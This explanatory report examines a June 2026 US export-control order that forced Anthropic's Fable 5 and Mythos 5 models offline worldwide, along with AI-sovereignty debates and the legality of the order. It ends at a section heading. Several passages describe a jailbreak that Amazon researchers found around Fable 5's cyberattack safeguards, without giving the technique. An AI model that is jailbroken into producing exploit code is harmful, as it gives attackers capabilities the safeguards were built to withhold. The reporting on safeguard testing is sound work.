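# Government kill switches over frontier AI and the case for and against AI sovereignty in allied countries

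## What would it mean for one government to switch off another country's AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. People in other countries mostly use these models over the internet, on computers run by the company or its suppliers, so a government with legal authority over the company can order it to stop serving users abroad. Politicians and lawyers call this power a kill switch. The US government used it in June 2026, when it ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two strongest models. Both were already in service, and both became unavailable worldwide.

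Many of the European politicians whose reactions Nolan (2026) collected in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* called for "sovereign AI", meaning that a country should control the models, computing infrastructure and data it relies on. How much of this control a country lacks depends on who owns each part of the AI services it uses.

### How a model reaches a user in Lyon

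Suppose a lawyer in Lyon asks a contract-review application to find the risky clauses in a contract. A French company owns the application but has probably not trained its own language model. The application sends the contract and the lawyer's question to an API, an interface through which software sends requests to a model on someone else's servers. The company behind the API decides who may have an account, and it can close one.

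The model behind the API runs on its weights, the numbers it learned in training (a trillion or more in the largest models). To answer the lawyer, a computer turns the text into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a reply, a fragment of a word at a time. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power, or "compute", can run the model. For most of the strongest models, only the developer and the cloud companies that host them have the weights.

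The computers are in data centres, and most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. They usually rent computing over the internet from cloud platforms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The lawyer's question may therefore involve two American companies, one that owns the model and one that owns the machine, even if the machine is in a suburb of Paris.

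The bottom layer is the chips. Nvidia, a Californian firm, supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The lawyer's program, at the top, is the only layer with French owners. Its maker could switch to Mistral, the French model developer, though Mistral's models lagged the American ones when Nolan wrote.

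Training a model produces a file of weights and can take more than a hundred days on very large clusters of chips. Running the trained model to answer each question is called inference. A government that orders a developer to stop serving foreigners interrupts inference but leaves the weights unchanged, so the service can resume when the government lifts the order.

Whether a foreign order can stop a model from running depends on who holds its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them, so others can use the model only as a service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a very large open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion weights. Stanford HAI classified 95 notable models from 2025 by type of release. The most common type was access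 through an API, with 45 models, followed by unrestricted open weights. Some developers publish weights but forbid commercial use or attach other conditions. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models, but users don't need it to keep a system running.

No government can recall model weights that thousands of people have copied, but it can put pressure on the sites that distribute the next release. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey study, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) therefore advise states to keep their own copies of the weights and the capacity to run them, rather than rely on being able to download them.

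### The kill switch and the long arm

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, presented a package of laws and proposals intended partly to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The fear, according to Euronews (2026), is that a foreign government could cut off access to hospitals or fighter jets. At the same press conference Virkkunen criticised the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, objects that she conflated the power to cut off systems with the power to demand data, which work differently.

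With the kill switch, a government stops a system from working by making a provider withdraw access or the updates the system needs. It does this mainly through sanctions and export controls (laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign recipients). With the long arm, a government leaves the system running and takes information out of it by compelling a provider to hand over data it holds abroad or to help with surveillance.

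Chavez gives examples of both the kill switch and the long arm. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Khan reportedly lost access to an email account that Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, but later corrected this testimony after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely. The evidence for the long arm comes from the providers' own transparency reports. In its report for the second half of 2025, Microsoft disclosed that it had handed over business content belonging to a European customer.

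In Chavez's words, the switch "follows American inputs", so a European-owned service that runs on American chips or models remains vulnerable. The long arm, the power to demand data, "follows the data", so it depends on whether an American company can reach that data. A defence against one power may do nothing against the other. For example, a customer who encrypts stored files and keeps the key leaves an American provider with nothing readable to hand over, but the provider can still lock the customer out. Encryption also helps less with AI than with storage, because a model normally has to process unencrypted text to answer, though newer hardware techniques are closing that gap.

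Chavez, who has held policy posts at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, also argues that European ownership rules would be expensive and give only limited protection. One can accept the distinction and still doubt that conclusion, because losing some American inputs would affect users sooner than losing others. A provider can close an API at once, while an installed server keeps working. Companies can also cut users off for their own reasons, which is a commercial risk rather than a kill switch. SpaceX, for example, limited Ukraine's use of Starlink, its satellite internet service, without any US order.

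### Chokepoints

Before frontier AI mattered much to governments, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) proposed a theory, in *Weaponized Interdependence*, of how a state can use networks to watch other countries or cut them off. In their account, large networks tend to grow hubs, a few nodes with far more connections than the rest, and much of the world's money and information travels through them. A state can use a hub against other countries only if it has legal authority over the hub and its own institutions allow it to give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman call this weaponized interdependence. They call watching what passes through the hub the panopticon effect, and cutting others off from the network the chokepoint effect.

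The kill switch corresponds to the chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's theory, and the long arm to the panopticon. In 2019 they thought the United States could both watch other states and cut them off in financial messaging, as long as its allies agreed. In internet communications they thought it could only watch, because it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand other states' removal from the network. The order to Anthropic concerned a product rather than the internet itself, but it shows a way around that limit, because export-control law let a US agency close a service that foreigners reach online. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI now fits the theory, with a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure behind them serving as the hub.

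Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose liberal account Farrell and Newman set out to revise, took a milder view, in which dependence runs in both directions, networks have several possible hubs, and lopsided positions tend to even out. The AI market partly supports this view. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes cutting customers off expensive, and those customers could switch to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski accept the point about revenue but note that it did not prevent the June 2026 order.

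### How concentrated is frontier AI?

Journalists and researchers often write that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI compute. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* gives this figure, as do Nolan, who credits Epoch AI, and Woodward and Rogoyski, who cite the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It probably comes from a May 2025 count by Epoch AI, which put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in the United States and 15% in China. A newer estimate from October 2026, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs records and domestic production figures. It found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, or a little over 80% together. Because the two methods differ, the lower total doesn't prove that compute has spread out.

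Those figures show where the chips are, but who owns them matters as much for a kill switch. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. GZERO Media, drawing on an Oxford University report, counts 87 AI computing hubs with American operators, 39 with Chinese ones and six with European ones. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which makes projections to 2031, puts Europe's share of global compute at around 5%.

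Models show a similar pattern. According to Stanford HAI, American institutions produced 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 30, South Korean institutions five and European institutions two, one in France and one in Britain. Epoch AI's staff pick these models by hand, so the list is not a complete count, and it includes many models that are not at the frontier. American or Chinese developers made all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models in the think tank's index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

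Europe's dependence is harder to put into one number. The claim that the EU gets over 80% of its technology from abroad comes from a European Parliament resolution of 22 January 2026, which the Italian think tank IAI cites in full. The figure covers digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, rather than all technology or AI specifically. *Digital Sovereignty Revisited*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, objects that the vast majority of value added in Europe's digital services comes from inside the EU. CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, also reports that the EU ran a digital trade surplus of $145 billion in 2024. These claims can all be true. For example, a hospital may spend most of its computing budget on local staff and contractors and still come to a halt if one American supplier withdraws.

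The cloud figures are firmer. According to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the European market. European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but their share fell from 29% to 15% because the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Nolan gives 70% as the EU's total reliance on foreign cloud services, which is too low because the figure covers only three companies. According to a European Parliament study summary (2025), public administrations also rely heavily on American clouds and on office software from Microsoft and Google.

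### What AI sovereignty means

AI sovereignty is a state's control over the AI it depends on, and a state can have more of it at one layer than at another. The word has a loose history. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, people have used "digital sovereignty" for everything from complete self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers in public purchasing. They prefer to ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer, and at what cost. The lawyer in Lyon could have the same contract reviewed in three ways:

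| Layer | American closed model through its API | Open-weight model on an American cloud | Open-weight model on French-owned servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | French company | French company | French company |
| Weights | American developer | User's own copy | User's own copy |
| Data centre and cloud | American company | American company | French company |
| Chip supply | Mostly American design, Taiwanese manufacture | Mostly American design, Taiwanese manufacture | Mostly American design, Taiwanese manufacture |

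A US order to the developer would cut off access through the API. An order to the cloud company would shut down the open model on its machines, although the user could move the weights elsewhere. On French-owned servers the model would keep running, and Washington could only hold up the next delivery of chips. Analysts call this last arrangement inference sovereignty, the ability to run capable models on infrastructure under national control, whoever trained them. If sovereignty required independence from foreign chip suppliers, this arrangement would not qualify and would fall in the same class as the API. The United States would not qualify either, because it depends on TSMC.

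*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. It scores a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), compute (C), control over models (M) and norms (N), meaning how well its AI fits local languages and values. The country's sovereignty is the weighted sum S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N, where the weights reflect the government's priorities and sum to one. The paper then sets sovereignty against openness to foreign technology and partners (O), also scored from 0 to 1. The benefit of openness, g·ln(1 + kO), grows more and more slowly, while the harm from exposure, p·O, grows at a constant rate. In this model, a government should open up until the added harm equals the added benefit, and complete isolation makes sense only if even the first step brings more harm than benefit.

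The formula captures the trade-off, but it is a poor guide to a cutoff because a high score on one pillar offsets a low score on another. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9 on data, compute and norms but 0.1 on models, because its public services all call a foreign API, would have a fairly high total of 0.7. One order to the foreign developer would still stop those services. Linåker, a researcher whom Euronews interviewed about the EU package, says that sovereignty does not require replacing every foreign system, and that the work lies in identifying and assessing the risks.

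## What happened when the United States cut off two AI models in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, so Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use it to fix weaknesses in their own systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each exchange and block anything that looks like preparation for a cyberattack. Anthropic set these classifiers so cautiously that they also blocked many harmless requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

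Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already poor. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The two sides also disagreed over who abroad could use Mythos. Anthropic gave an earlier version to 12 American companies in April and then to about 40 more. When foreign governments and firms asked for access too, Anthropic gave Washington a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company then added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved and on other press reports, says one of these was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the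 company cut the firm off quickly when the government asked. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration first threatened export controls during this dispute, a couple of weeks before the June order.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

In the days after the release, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, in Fable 5. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud. It reported the problem to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the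 White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 pm Eastern time the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor and left the models running.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In the order, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the News Times (2026), but he cited laws on civilian technology that an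 adversary's military could use for intelligence work. Both models were offline by about 10 pm, which was 4 am on Saturday in Paris.

### Why an order about foreigners reached Americans

Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown, and on paper Americans in the United States could keep using Fable 5 while Anthropic applied for licences to serve everyone else. But the order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because US officials treat giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology as an export to that person's country. This rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

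Like the lawyer in Lyon, many of Anthropic's users reach its models through another company's product or an automated program, and Anthropic cannot see who they are. The National Law Review warned businesses that the licence requirement might cover all this indirect use, and that some of their tools could be switching to the newest model automatically. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers, having judged that compliance required it. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks this was probably the only practical way to obey, as he writes in *The Anthropic episode*, an essay for a privacy professionals' association. He is one of the main critics of the view that Washington was punishing Europe.

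Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working, so customers could switch to them and accept weaker answers. Rival companies' models also stayed available. An administration official told Axios that none of the rival models was more capable than Mythos.

The shutdown affected the public, businesses and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and its business customers included many of Europe's largest companies, according to Fortune (2026). Customers who used it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services also lost access. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Legion LegalTech, another customer, sued the US government on 23 June. Anthropic's foreign-born staff lost tools that many of them needed for their work.

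Mythos 5 was harder for network defenders to replace, because Anthropic considered it better at their work than any other model. The EU's cybersecurity agency had just secured a promise of access. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

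### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. The next day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Donald Trump attended the same session of the G7 summit in Évian, where Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. In a second letter, on 26 June, he dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported that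 the list covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a third letter on 30 June, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* in Bloomberg.

Published accounts disagree about some of these dates, partly because they mix up the end of the legal controls with the return of the service. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, has the public regaining Fable 5 on 30 June, but that was the day the controls ended, and users got the model back on 1 July. The German Marshall Fund puts the partial return of Mythos 5 on 30 June, although the government had approved it on 26 June and Anthropic began restoring access then. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) places the second letter one week after the first, when two weeks separated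 them. Anthropic's own posts and the reports on the letters give this sequence:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Still offline | Approved for more than 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted; talks continue about wider access for partners |
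| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms, with the outside clouds to follow | Available again to approved users |

Fable 5 was offline for a little over 18 days. Mythos 5 came back sooner for the listed American organisations and later for others. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to the wider group of Glasswing partners, including those outside the United States.

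Anthropic made concessions to get the controls lifted. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts more harmless programming work. It promised government evaluators earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Ten days before the June order, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily show the government their models up to 30 days before release. After the June order, it was harder to see this as voluntary. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that companies now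 know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the executive order, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The dispute over the cause

The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was and about who refused to deal with it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the problem and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

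Anthropic says the government offered only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor, already known flaws. The company also says it cleared the release in advance, but accounts of this differ. One of its sources told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times without hearing an objection, which would not amount to approval. In a later article, the company said it had "explicit approval".

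Two weeks into the shutdown, Anthropic had better evidence. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw, and every model on which Anthropic tried the same task could produce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved came to think Amazon's report was misleading, for much the same reason.

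This does not settle whether the alarm was reasonable on 12 June. Anthropic tested what Amazon's researchers had obtained, but officials may have feared what else a gap in the safeguards could let through. Anthropic says that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. There was no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, and Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate a jailbreak partly on how much it adds to what existing tools can do. Amazon's finding would score low on that measure, which Anthropic proposed after the event.

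Kessler gave the government's fullest public defence of the order at the July hearing. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns. Asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. By late July, Rasser wrote, it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims. Anthropic has the stronger case on the narrow question of what the jailbreak produced, even allowing for its commercial interest.

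Some observers suspected a political motive. Dean Ball, who worked briefly in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The president had called Anthropic an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". A White House official said the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the order.

### How European leaders reacted

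French politicians across the political spectrum drew the same lesson. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called for support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." The former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, saying that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it. In Britain, the former security minister Tom Tugendhat also blamed his own country for putting safety rules ahead of building competitive AI. "This is something that we have always known, but never really felt," Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology regulation, told Nolan.

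The European Commission was more measured. On 14 June its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns that had to be addressed, but without discriminating against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. The Decoder quotes him calling the issue a "shared challenge". By the G7 summit he sounded more aggrieved, and challenged journalists to find "a more trusted partner than Europe". The timing was awkward. Bertuzzi points out in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that Brussels was about to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals.

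On 17 June, in reply to a question from the deputy Xavier Albertini (2026), the French government told the National Assembly that its domestic intelligence service was replacing the American data company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision. The minister said France was "unplugging" Palantir and called the word apt. The announcement came only five days after the shutdown, so the decision was probably well under way beforehand.

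### Was Europe the target?

Philippe Latombe, a French MP who has challenged the EU–US data-transfer agreement in court, called the order a clear case of a kill switch. He said it refuted those who had claimed that Washington would never order a general disruption of digital services against Europe. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government on AI, called the order the "materialisation" of the kill switch and said that it deliberately targeted non-American users. The council saw the order as part of the US campaign to contain China, intended partly to stop Chinese laboratories from training their own models on the outputs of American ones, a technique known as distillation.

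Christakis thinks that both the MP and the council misread the order. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans, which would make little sense if they were singling out Europe. When that failed, they turned to export controls, which apply to foreigners and which he considers the only legal tool they could have used that evening. In his view, the order distinguished by nationality because of the law, not because officials wanted to exclude Europeans, and in practice Americans lost the models too. He does not defend the order, pointing out that it covered a French or British defender of a power grid but not an American criminal. He also thinks European governments would have faced pressure to act on a similar warning about a dangerous model, though he criticises the American secrecy and failure to consult allies.

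The council's theory about distillation fits the facts poorly. Anthropic already prohibited access from China, and Lutnick lifted the controls once the company had dealt with the jailbreak, even though that fix would not have stopped anyone from training on Fable 5's answers. The legal provisions Lutnick cited also concerned the militaries of adversaries, not those of European allies.

But Christakis's explanation fits Fable 5 better than Mythos 5. Anthropic had always given Mythos 5 fewer safeguards because only vetted partners could use it, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards is not an obvious reason to cut those partners off. The earlier quarrel over the Korean telecoms firm is a more natural explanation. Officials were already worried about which foreign organisations had Mythos, and the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out,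 according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. So foreign access was probably a real concern for Mythos 5, not just a side effect of the law. However, the suspicion was about links to China, and it fell on a company in an allied country.

The listed American organisations could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, as could their foreign employees, while European agencies and companies had to wait. European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions in Washington. The order of return need not reflect hostility to Europe, since Anthropic itself had started with American partners in April. But once the administration could choose who got the model back, it put American institutions first and made no separate provision for allied governments.

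On the evidence so far, Christakis is right that Washington did not aim the order at Europe. But many of the politicians he criticises had a point that holds whether or not Europe was the target. Fortune called foreign customers "collateral damage" in a dispute between an American company and its government. That is some comfort to a diplomat, who can hope the next dispute will not happen, but less to a hospital, which loses the service either way and has even less chance of foreseeing a cutoff that is not aimed at its country.

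Latombe's broader claim, that Washington would order a general disruption of digital services against Europe, goes well beyond what happened. The order covered two models from one company, and customers could fall back on older ones. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have relied on it. The shutdown showed that a US agency could force a frontier model offline worldwide in under five hours, but it is poor evidence of how much damage Europe would suffer if Washington cut off a model that hospitals and banks had spent years building into their work.

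## Which laws let a government order such a cutoff?

Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs exports of goods, software and technical know-how that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that Jeffrey Kessler heads, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS had never enforced these rules to control access to an AI model, and lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover such access.

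### From a public list to a private letter

BIS usually controls an item by describing it in technical terms and giving it a number on the Commerce Control List, such as 3A090 for the most advanced AI chips. A company that wants to ship a listed item to a restricted destination applies for a licence, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Because the list is public, foreign buyers can look up which items they might lose access to.

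An is-informed letter is quicker and private. BIS tells one company that a certain kind of transaction needs a licence, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it published a broader rule. At the July hearing, Kessler said that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the three departments that review licences. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies, S&P Global reported.

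Ignoring such a letter is risky because a wilful breach of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison. The letters are also hard to challenge in court because the Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which people usually sue federal agencies.

The June letter covered foreigners inside the United States through the deemed export rule. Under that rule, any release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. American citizens and green-card holders do not count as foreign.

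### The two provisions Lutnick cited

The letter's first legal ground was section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. He did not explain which military-intelligence use the models would serve, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, was among the users who lost access.

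A worldwide licence requirement can be defended on the ground that a control covering only China would be easy to evade, since a Chinese intelligence officer could use Fable 5 through a front company in Lyon. Lutnick seems to have reasoned this way. When he withdrew the controls on 30 June, he referred to a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks" that the models now presented, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. The diversion argument would also apply to almost any online service, because a spy could use it through a front company.

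Lutnick's other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This suits a worldwide order better because it concerns the technology rather than the recipient, but section 4817(b)(2) requires interagency and public notice steps. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether his department had completed them. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), set a deadline of 26 June for his answer. Kessler testified in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review, which suggests that the department had skipped those steps.

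Section 744.22 allows quick action by private letter but covers a limited set of countries, while section 4817 can cover a technology everywhere but requires consultation first. Lutnick needed both speed and breadth, and nobody has tested in court whether a commerce secretary can combine the two sections to get them.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Both provisions apply only if something has been exported. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers whether the export might be the model's weights, its answers, or access to the running model. He thinks the government had at least a plausible legal framework.

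A model's weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but API users never receive them. A control on weights alone would therefore affect only the developer's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein warns that those staff might include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

The argument about answers starts from the definition of technology, which includes information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item. Working code for a cyberattack might qualify, but a summary of a French contract would not. The Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone build or use. It also argues that answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, so foreign users had at most potential access to dangerous ones, and BIS wrote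 in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Rozenshtein adds that concern about some answers would justify a ban on all use only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

The remaining question is whether access itself counts as an export, and BIS's own past advice weakens the government's case. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting customers use software or computing power on a provider's servers is not an export, because the provider sends them no software or technology. Mayer Brown notes that businesses relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. The Harvard Law Review applies the same reasoning to Fable 5, whose users send a prompt and get back text without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. It calls treating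 this exchange as a release "a considerable stretch".

The government's best reply is that access might give away some of the technology through distillation, in which a laboratory trains its own model on another's answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The Review argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make access a controlled release.

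This comparison is weaker for users abroad, because the exemption applies to foreigners inside the United States, whereas sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. A user in Paris has to rely on the simpler argument that the model never left the server. Even so, distillation takes enormous numbers of queries, which would be a reason to limit suspicious customers rather than require a licence for a hospital.

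Even if the government had won this argument, Anthropic might have had a defence. The regulations do not cover software that its owner has published. If letting the public use Fable 5 counted as releasing it, Anthropic had released it to nearly everyone and could argue that it was published. The Harvard Law Review considers this exception a plausible defence. The exception would not have helped with Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

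It isn't certain that Lutnick's wording covered remote use. He required a licence to send the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that the letter defined sending partly as taking the model out of the United States, which need not include answering a prompt from abroad. Anthropic read the letter as covering remote access. Officials had spent that day asking the company to withdraw the models, so they can hardly have meant only the weights.

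The critics have the better argument about what the law allowed in June. BIS had said for years that remote use was not an export, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to change that, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had the power. Anthropic still complied the same evening, and the models went offline. It could have kept serving foreigners and defended itself later, but it would have risked criminal charges.

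### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The one known court challenge to the order came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, and Anthropic was not a party. Legion, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the letter would have excluded them even if Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running for Americans. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and the law on economic sanctions (MLex, *Anthropic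 customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

Legion dropped the suit once access returned, so no judge ruled on whether using a model is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Future challengers may also fail to get a ruling, because an 18-day cutoff will probably end before a court decides the case, and the company that receives the letter usually has more to gain from negotiating than from suing.

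### Sanctions and the Defense Production Act

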